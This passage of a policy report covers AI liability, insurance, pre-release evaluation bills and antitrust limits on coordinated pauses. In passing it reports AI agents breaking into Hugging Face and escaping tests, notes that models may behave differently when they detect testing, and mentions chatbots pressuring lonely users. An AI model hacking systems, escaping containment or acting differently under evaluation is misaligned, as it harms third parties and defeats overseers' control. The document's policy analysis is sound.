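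Losses that happen together are harder to insure. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are unrelated, an insurer covering them all can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If they all rely on the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but many insurers would not survive the bad year. According to aicentral's article *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. The article argues that they can't price a failure in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims.

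The insurance available for AI errors is limited. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million. A single Minnesota solar company is seeking more than twice that from Google, because Google's AI search summary described a nonexistent state lawsuit against the company. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

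A law requiring $5 billion of insurance tomorrow would therefore amount to a ban. Legislators could raise the requirement as the market grows, or let large developers set aside their own money instead. Some industry officials want the government to cover the largest losses. That would make insurance easier to sell, but taxpayers would bear the risk unless developers paid the government a realistic premium.

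Insurance can't replace liability. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. Even if a state required insurance, premiums would reflect what courts might award, which could be far less than the harm.

### Liability law and insurance in late 2026

The US Congress has not decided who pays when a frontier model harms a third party, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes a dispute over whether to shield developers from liability. In the meantime, courts apply older law. Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what users post, probably doesn't protect companies whose models write the content. Schonander and MacCarthy call this the general view in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026) and note that defamation and wrongful-death suits are under way.

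States have been cautious about going further. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included liability for developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that three later state bills dropped SB 1047's liability provisions and focused on transparency.

Members of Congress have proposed several liability laws, none of which has passed.

| Proposal | When a developer would be liable |
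|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Its product has a defective design, lacks adequate warnings or breaks an express promise. The bill also provides for strict liability. |
| Trump America AI Act, a draft (March 2026) | Its system causes harm, including financial or psychological harm, under negligence, strict liability or warranty rules. |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. |
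| CLAIM Act, a draft (October 2026) | Its agent harms a third party, who would find it easier to sue. |

Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that the AI LEAD Act would let victims use circumstantial evidence of a defect, making their cases easier to prove. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, as would the Trump America AI Act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

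The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the wording of these bills matters. OpenAI attributes it mainly to a model that it used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The AI LEAD Act may not cover a model that the company never released, because its rule on defective design considers what the developer could have done "at the time of sale or distribution" (congress.wiki). The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply only if the harm reached its thresholds. The AI Agent Accountability Act fits best, because it concerns hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the act would add criminal liability, which can deter executives even when their company couldn't pay the damages.

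Contracts are shifting responsibility for harm from developers to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This might work if customers could judge the risk and demand a lower price, but most can't inspect the model, and their own insurance may no longer cover its mistakes. Standard forms introduced in January 2026 let insurers exclude injury, property damage and defamation caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

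Some insurers are starting to sell separate cover for AI. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Such policies protect the businesses that use agents but do little to close the gap in cover for developers.

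The European Union has gone further on product liability. Its revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The directive covers injury and damage to private property but not purely financial losses. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

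American law could change after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. They are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and could veto the bills, although the Republican senator Josh Hawley is among the strongest supporters of making developers liable.

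## Standards, outside evaluation and approval before release

Liability and taxes leave each developer to decide how careful to be. A government can instead set a minimum level of care for all developers. It might require certain tests, have outsiders check the results, or forbid a release until someone has approved it.

A minimum standard can end a race that no firm would gain by leaving on its own. In the two-firm game where a disaster costs each firm 200, both firms rush and each earns 20 on average. A firm that waits while its rival rushes earns nothing on average, because the rival takes most of the market and may still cause a disaster. If a rule makes both firms wait, each earns 50.

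The penalty for breaking the rule can be modest. A firm gains 10 more by rushing than by waiting if its rival waits, and 20 more if its rival rushes, so a fine of 25 on every rushed release would make it wait in either case. If inspectors catch only one rushed release in four, the fine has to exceed 80.

Senator Adam Schiff argued in October 2026 that companies that put safety first risk falling behind unless all companies face the same safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

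The minimum standard has to cover every serious competitor. If it binds only one of the two firms, that firm waits and can expect to gain nothing, while the other rushes, and the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to 10%.

### Rules in force and proposals

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

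In the United States, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. It relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) gives the companies until 31 December to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before the standards are due.

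Congress is considering three main bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, is still a discussion draft.

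In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and for giving the government power to block releases. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates attacked it as too weak.

| System | Who tests | Who can stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The developer, and the Commission or its experts if they choose | The Commission | Serious, well-supported concern about a systemic risk, or a breach of the rules |
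| White House accord (voluntary) | An auditor the company hires | Nobody, under the accord | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The regulator | The developer lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
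| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion of damage, from listed causes |

American politicians also disagree about whether federal law should stop states from setting stricter AI rules. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, so it is weak evidence for blocking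 stricter state rules.

### Which developers the rules cover

Legislators usually try to spare small companies by setting thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of FRONTIER has three tiers:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the government about serious incidents.
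- If it also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it must publish a safety framework, follow it and have an auditor check this every year.
- If it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, it must also hire a licensed verifier.

A company moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds. One that had raised $20 billion from investors, spent it all on development and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it had the most dangerous model in the country. Anthropic's June framework would avoid this gap. It would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

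The threshold for computing power may also become too high. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and FRONTIER would not treat those as frontier models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. Yet the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) directs the regulator to consider gains in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold.

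### What evaluators look for

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that outside testers assess a model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could bring on the other three sooner. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

FRONTIER's verifiers would instead judge whether a company's safety framework, governance and safeguards are good enough, which is closer to inspecting an airline's maintenance department than to testing its planes. "Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, if a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion and a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the standard would accept any chance of disaster below 20%. It also doesn't consider who benefits, although the developer and its customers would get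 most of the gains and anyone might suffer the disaster.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but cannot yet tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. If so, a stricter law that required proof of safety would either ban every model or accept paperwork instead of proof.

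Evaluators can still support narrower claims. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 300 independent attempts, they can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Showing that it succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 failures in a row. Even that would prove little if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Amodei's proposal and FRONTIER both leave out flattery and compulsive use. A companion chatbot could pass every test for biological weapons risk and still pressure lonely users to keep chatting, so these evaluations can't replace rules on what products are optimised for.

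### Who does the testing

The sponsors of FRONTIER prefer private verifiers to a federal agency because they expect the verifiers to adapt faster, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues instead that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be both faster and more independent than a private verification industry built from scratch.

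The second argument is stronger for the next few years. A market helps when many buyers can compare many sellers, but here a few companies would be choosing among a few verifiers. Private verifiers would become more useful if the number of developers grew or if evaluators had to try many competing methods.

The quality of private testing depends on what verifiers lose if they test badly. The July version of FRONTIER would give them a reason to report problems. The regulator would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

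Anthropic's leaked draft has no such mechanism. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators could certify themselves, and that developers could choose and pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), expects such auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. That would be a race to the bottom among the auditors who are supposed to prevent one among developers.

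Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for AI. Such a body could supply the common tests that the leaked draft lacks and update them faster than a legislature could. But a standard restrains a company only if a law or contract requires the company to follow it. If developers paid for the body and supplied its experts, it would also have the same trouble staying independent as an evaluator they hire.

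### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

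OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements address a weakness of ordinary audits. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't find out that a team asked for more time and didn't get it. An evaluator working inside the developer can read the team's discussions, follow a model from its first internal use and notice when a test is dropped from the plan.

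The details of publication matter as much as an assessor's access. If OpenAI asks an assessor three weeks before a launch to delay publication by a month, the public will read the findings after the launch. Redactions are harder to judge than delays, because readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or described the main danger. Reports should mark each redaction, give its length and the reason for it, and record whether the assessor objected.

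Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR's staff can only advise and publish, and can't stop a training run or a release. The SAFE AI Act would close much of this gap by putting government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release.

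### Who may block a release, and on what proof

When the evidence is uncertain, the outcome often depends on who has to prove what. Suppose evaluators see a 5% chance that a new model would give decisive help to someone planning a biological attack. Under a licensing system such as MONITOR, the developer needs approval, and the regulator could refuse it because of that 5% chance. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

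Under the July version of FRONTIER, the government would have to act to stop a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The 5% might be enough for such a finding. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". A small but serious risk that exists today arguably meets both definitions, though a developer's lawyers would surely say that the disaster itself must be imminent.

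Anthropic's leaked draft would make it hardest for the government to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Hashim, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

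Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. In June 2026, US export controls forced it to halt access to its two most advanced models for 19 days, until 1 July, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. A government that can stop a model for safety reasons might also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. In his June essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism for this reason.

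Time-limited orders and written reasons offer some of that protection without making dangerous models so hard to stop. Under FRONTIER, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. But FRONTIER would limit only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so it might not have prevented a halt under export controls. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

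Whoever issues the order needs a penalty that large companies will notice. FRONTIER sets a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order. For a company with revenue of $100 million a day, the maximum fine for a single violation would be 10% of revenue, which it might accept if it expected a decisive lead. FRONTIER also makes wilful violations a crime, so executives could face prison, which a company can't absorb as it could a fine.

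### How fast the system has to work

Under FRONTIER, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the developer if there was no time to do so. Anthropic's draft also gives evaluators 72 hours, but the government would then have to prepare a case and wait for a judge to rule.

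New laws also take time to start. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although its emergency powers would begin almost at once. A company that releases a model every three months would release six before the main rules applied.

Approval before release is the slowest system to run, because every model has to pass through it. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, for a total of 30 a year. An agency with three teams that spend six weeks on each model can assess 26. The other four must either wait, in which case their developers lose the lead they were competing for, or be released after a superficial check. With a fourth team, the agency could assess all 30 and about four more. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise argues that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, would have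 power over releases only to the extent that it could keep up with them.

### When punishing every risk does harm

Speed and strictness can also hinder useful products. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) return to the race model, in which risk-taking benefits all the developers if the chance of a setback is below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, developers in the model still take risks but are worse off for it.

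The paper first examines a penalty that slows down any developer who does unsafe work. In one version, an outside institution cuts an offender's speed from 1.5 times a safe developer's speed to 0.5 times. Suppose the chance of a setback is 10% and the prize is worth 1 per step of work. Without the penalty, two risk-takers can each expect about 0.68 per step, compared with 0.5 for two safe developers. With it, they can each expect about 0.23, so they switch to safe work and earn about a quarter less than they could have without the penalty. A regulator could avoid this loss by punishing unsafe work only when the risk is high, but it may not know the risk until people are already using the technology.

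The alternative is to punish only broken promises. Before a race, two developers can agree to work safely. If either refuses, both may take risks without a penalty. If both agree and one cheats, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. This succeeds when each developer works safely only if the other has also promised to.

At a 10% risk, developers do better by refusing to commit to an agreement, and useful innovation continues. At 50%, two developers that take risks have an expected payoff of 0.375 each, compared with 0.5 each if they keep an agreement. A developer that refuses also can't take advantage of a careful rival, because the rival is careful only under an agreement. Agreements therefore spread in most of the range where developers need them. At higher risks, developers work safely without one.

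Penalties imposed by rivals must not slow those rivals down much. If punishing a cheat reduces a rival's speed from 1 to 0.7, the rival still outpaces the cheat, whose speed has fallen to 0.5. But if punishing brings the rival to a standstill, the cheat gets ahead, and making false promises becomes advantageous.

This result is a good argument against penalising every shortcut in low-risk products. It is much weaker for AI systems that could kill bystanders, because the model includes only the developers' earnings. The threat that enforces the agreements is also dangerous for such systems, because when one developer refuses to be careful, the other stops being careful too.

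The White House accord lacks the penalties that make voluntary commitments work in the model. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no fine. FRONTIER's middle tier is closer to the model, since a large developer would write its own safety framework and pay up to $1 million a day for breaching it. However, the developer couldn't refuse to have a framework, as developers in the model can.

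### How evaluation fails, and how to notice

**Evaluators come to depend on the companies.** *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners control nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. An evaluator may need a developer's computers to run tests and may hope to work for that developer later. Warning signs include a developer that changes evaluators after a critical report and a long series of assessments that never delays a release or changes a safeguard. A regulator can also test evaluators directly by planting ten hidden faults in a model and giving it to them to assess. If they find only two, their clean reports on other models are weak evidence that those models have no faults.

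**The tests come after the model is in use.** A test before public release comes too late if the company has spent months using the model for its own research. It also would not have covered the internal model that OpenAI mainly blames for the break-in at Hugging Face. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act both cover internal use. To see whether such rules work, a regulator should record when staff first use each model and when an outsider first tests it. If the gap grows, or if most serious incidents involve models that no outsider has tested, the tests come too late.

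**Established companies shape the rules.** OpenAI's lobbyists have backed parts of FRONTIER, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The newsletter warns that if only three firms could carry out inspections and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would work like a ban. It acknowledges that FRONTIER would require only very large developers to hire a verifier. Those companies spend at least $10 billion over three years, so even a $30 million assessment would add less than 1% to their yearly costs. Waiting times are a greater threat than fees to a developer that has just become large enough to need a verifier, so a regulator should publish them separately for new and established developers.

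Influence can also make rules too lenient. When Amodei published his proposal in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. By October, critics were attacking the company's draft bill as too lenient. Anthropic has since called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would revise it. A new law's requirements are probably too low if no established company has to change a test, a safeguard or a release date when the law takes effect.

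**Deadlines pass without action.** The accord's first deadline, on 31 December 2026, will be an early test. A company could meet it by naming an auditor and revealing nothing else, so outsiders should check whether it also discloses the auditor's scope, access to unreleased models and right to publish. The signs that a binding law is poorly enforced are unfilled posts at the regulator, late reports that bring no fine, and approvals that speed up as the backlog grows, with no added staff.

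## Agreements between competitors to slow down, and competition law

Companies that want to slow down could agree to do so among themselves without waiting for a law. In the two-firm game, such an agreement is most useful when each firm would wait if it were sure the other would too. But US competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly looks much like an agreement of that kind.

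### From a staff statement to a lawsuit

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

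The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 people had signed by the next day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was notably absent. In an early count, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so it was partly company policy rather than a staff revolt.

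On 3 September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted developers to negotiate the framework jointly and let outsiders verify it. They left its contents to the companies and added that it should not replace government action.

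Nine days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. AI had begun to speed up its own development, he argued, and the summer's incidents showed that safety work was falling behind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes his plan, which has three steps:

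1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with those that benefit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders check what the company does but doesn't slow it down. For the second step, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

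Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit independent evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the full plan. President Trump rejected the calls and described fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

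On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and want an injunction and triple damages (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

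In late October, the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the case and go to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*).

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation requires at least two parties, so a company that slows down on its own does not break this law.

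A court can infer an agreement from meetings, messages or public statements, even if there is no written contract. But rivals that only watch and copy one another have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege more than such parallel behaviour.

This makes the consumers' case difficult. "Dario is right" contains no date, limit or promise, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after the essay, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show that anyone slowed down. The private talks that Lehane mentioned would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger if the companies compared training schedules, but would prove little if they compared defences against hacking.

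The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. Judges should be wary of this argument, because if asking whether a plan is lawful counts against a company, its lawyers will advise it not to ask, and regulators will hear about risky plans later or not at all.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the form of an output limit, because competitors promise one another to stop developing and releasing products.

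A safety justification might not make a pause lawful, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers who defended a pause by saying that competition makes them careless would be making much the same argument.

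Felstead suggests that courts might treat frontier AI differently because it could cause catastrophic harm, including to people who never bought the product. That distinction is weaker than it looks, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. Developers would do better to stress how limited their agreement was. The engineers banned price bids on every project, whereas a pause could apply only to models that had failed a safety test, and only until the developer fixed the problem.

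The legal risk therefore depends on the agreement's design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four designs in *Coordinated Pausing*, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Design | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low |
| Joint agreement | A promise to its competitors | High, and possibly illegal whatever the reason |
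| Shared auditor | Its contract with an auditor, which can pause all members if one model fails | Lower than for a joint agreement, but still real |
| Legal duty | A law | Very low |

For a joint pause to hold, developers need firm commitments, duties to notify one another, inspections and penalties for cheating, but all of these are also evidence of an agreement to limit output. A vague pact would be safer in court, but it would give each developer little assurance that the others were pausing.

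The possible damages alone may deter a careful company from agreeing to a pause. If a court found that a pause had cost customers $1 billion, triple damages would come to $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials decide not to.

### What competitors can already discuss

Companies can do much useful safety work without limiting output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same reasoning to AI. The examples in this table follow its distinctions.

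| What two developers do | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a new attack and how to block it | Low | Each still decides what to build and sell |
| Share reports of agents that escaped a test | Low | The reports describe a fault, not business plans |
| Test models jointly | Usually low | The work should make products safer, if they share no more than it requires |
| Adopt the same safety standard | Varies | The standard could keep smaller rivals out |
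| Compare unreleased capabilities or launch dates | High | Each can adjust its own plans to match |
| Agree to delay a launch or cap training | Highest | This limits output directly |

The top rows cover many of the practical lessons from the Hugging Face incident. A developer could tell its rivals how its agents got out without revealing when it plans to release its next model. To lower the risk further, the companies could exchange reports through engineers who have no say over prices or launches, and keep a record of each meeting.

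This distinction also explains why Lehane saw no need for a waiver while Amodei asked for one. Lehane was referring to talks about safety. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei's plan also includes possible limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. These limits fall in the bottom row of the table.

### The legal routes compared

A government that wants developers to cooperate on more than threat reports has several options, including leaving the law alone.

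| Route | Would it allow a joint slowdown? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Only at serious legal risk | Fear of lawsuits may also deter harmless cooperation |
| Guidance from regulators | Perhaps, if the guidance covers it | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Narrow waiver | Yes, within its terms | Leading companies could use it against smaller rivals |
| Standards body | It could set common tests, but a limit on pace would still be risky | Members could write standards that suit themselves |
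| Government rule | Developers would need no agreement | Legislation is slow and may set the wrong limit |

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it when it is legitimate. Miller, a competition lawyer, also thinks the law leaves more room for joint work than the debate over an exemption suggests. They are probably right about sharing information about threats and testing models, but neither argument makes a joint cap on training legally safe.

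**Guidance.** The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan, and the FTC can issue advisory opinions. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies are also revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants the new version to explain when courts could judge a pause by the rule of reason. Guidance doesn't bind the courts, though they may find it persuasive, and it would not have prevented the consumers' lawsuit.

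Companies were slow to use this route. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, as Koenig reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

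Regulators can promise not to sue, but only Congress can create an exemption that also stops private lawsuits. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, because the regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption lets established companies cooperate.

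A waiver also puts no pressure on developers that don't want to join. If four companies use the waiver to slow down together and a fifth refuses, the fifth gains customers and may become the leader.

Competitors could agree on safety tests through a standards body. Courts are used to industry standards, and a common test for dangerous capabilities would help customers compare products. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some joint research and standards work partial protection, but Holland & Knight consider it insufficient for pacing agreements. A standard such as "no release until the model passes this test" is easier to defend than "no release before June", because a company that works faster or better can still get ahead.

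Felstead regards a government rule as the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal duty to stop has not conspired with anyone. A rule also binds developers that refuse to cooperate. US courts generally protect companies that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so the July statement is much safer legally than a private pact.

Amodei goes further in a second essay. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, it sets out five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

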